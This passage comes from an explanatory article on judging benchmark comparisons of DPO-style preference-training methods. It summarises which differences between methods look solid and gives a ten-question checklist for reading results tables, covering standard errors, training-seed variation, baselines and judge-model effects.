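The retests found little evidence that DPO's close relatives differ from it when every method is tuned with similar care. Four pairwise methods were indistinguishable at 8 billion parameters, and Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants with default settings was also inconclusive about most differences. But each difference had a standard error of about 1 point, not counting training noise, so these studies could easily miss a real improvement of 2 points.

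A method's rank in one setup is also weak evidence of its rank in another. SimPO was about 10 points worse than DPO in Li's repeated runs at 1.5 billion parameters, but it was in the better group in the tuned comparison at 8 billion. IPO also did well in that comparison, but it gave no improvement on one of the tasks with the 2-billion-parameter model. The studies differ in model, data, tuning and grading, and Spangher and colleagues used a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training.

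The differences that look solid are all much larger:

| Difference | Size in points | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training after supervised fine-tuning, against supervised fine-tuning alone, 8 billion parameters | 11 to 18 on AlpacaEval 2 | The judge's preferences |
| Pairwise against pointwise losses, 8 billion | 5.1 on AlpacaEval 2 | No clear difference at 3 billion |
| ORPO in two stages instead of one, 8 billion | 9.3 on AlpacaEval 2 | One training run per setting |
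| Oat-Zero against its base model, 7 billion | 15.1 on MATH-500 | Ordinary instruction tuning gains as much |
| OpenThinker against an instruction-tuned model, 7 billion | 18 to 19 on AIME | Training data from a stronger model |
| CPO against DPO from a damaged starting model, 8 billion | 5.1 to 7.9 on AlpacaEval 2 | One paper, with artificially damaged models |

None of these studies reports how much scores vary when a model is retrained with the same settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one published checkpoint per model, and Spangher and colleagues did many training runs but don't report the spread between them. The differences in the table are convincing mainly because they exceed the usual variation between training seeds, which is a point or two in most published measurements.

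### Questions to ask about a results table

A reader can answer most of these questions from the paper itself, and the first three take about a minute.

1. How many questions does the lead amount to? Multiply the lead by the number of questions. On a 30-problem competition, a lead of 3.3 points is one problem.
2. What do the error figures measure? They may be standard deviations, standard errors, or 90% or 95% intervals. They may also describe new questions, new answers or new training runs, and only the last of these supports a claim about the method.
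3. Is the lead larger than about twice the standard error of one score? If the paper gives no standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) is a good substitute for right-or-wrong marks. On AlpacaEval 2, leads below about 2.5 points fail this check when win rates are near 25%.
4. How many times did the authors train each method? With one run each, a lead of a point or two is compatible with two equally good methods.
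5. Did the authors run the baseline themselves, with the same prompt, sampling settings, software and length limit? A baseline score copied from another paper may differ by several points for reasons unrelated to training.
6. How many settings did they try for each method, and which questions decided between them? If the new method had more trials than the baseline, part of the lead may be selection.
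7. How many methods and benchmarks does the table contain? One of ten equally good methods has to come first, so a top position means more if the authors named the main comparison in advance.
8. If a judge model graded the answers, did their length or format change, and does the lead hold with a different judge?
9. Does the lead appear again on another model, or on questions written after the method was developed?
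10. Have the authors published the marks for each question? With those, a reader can run the paired test that the paper left out.
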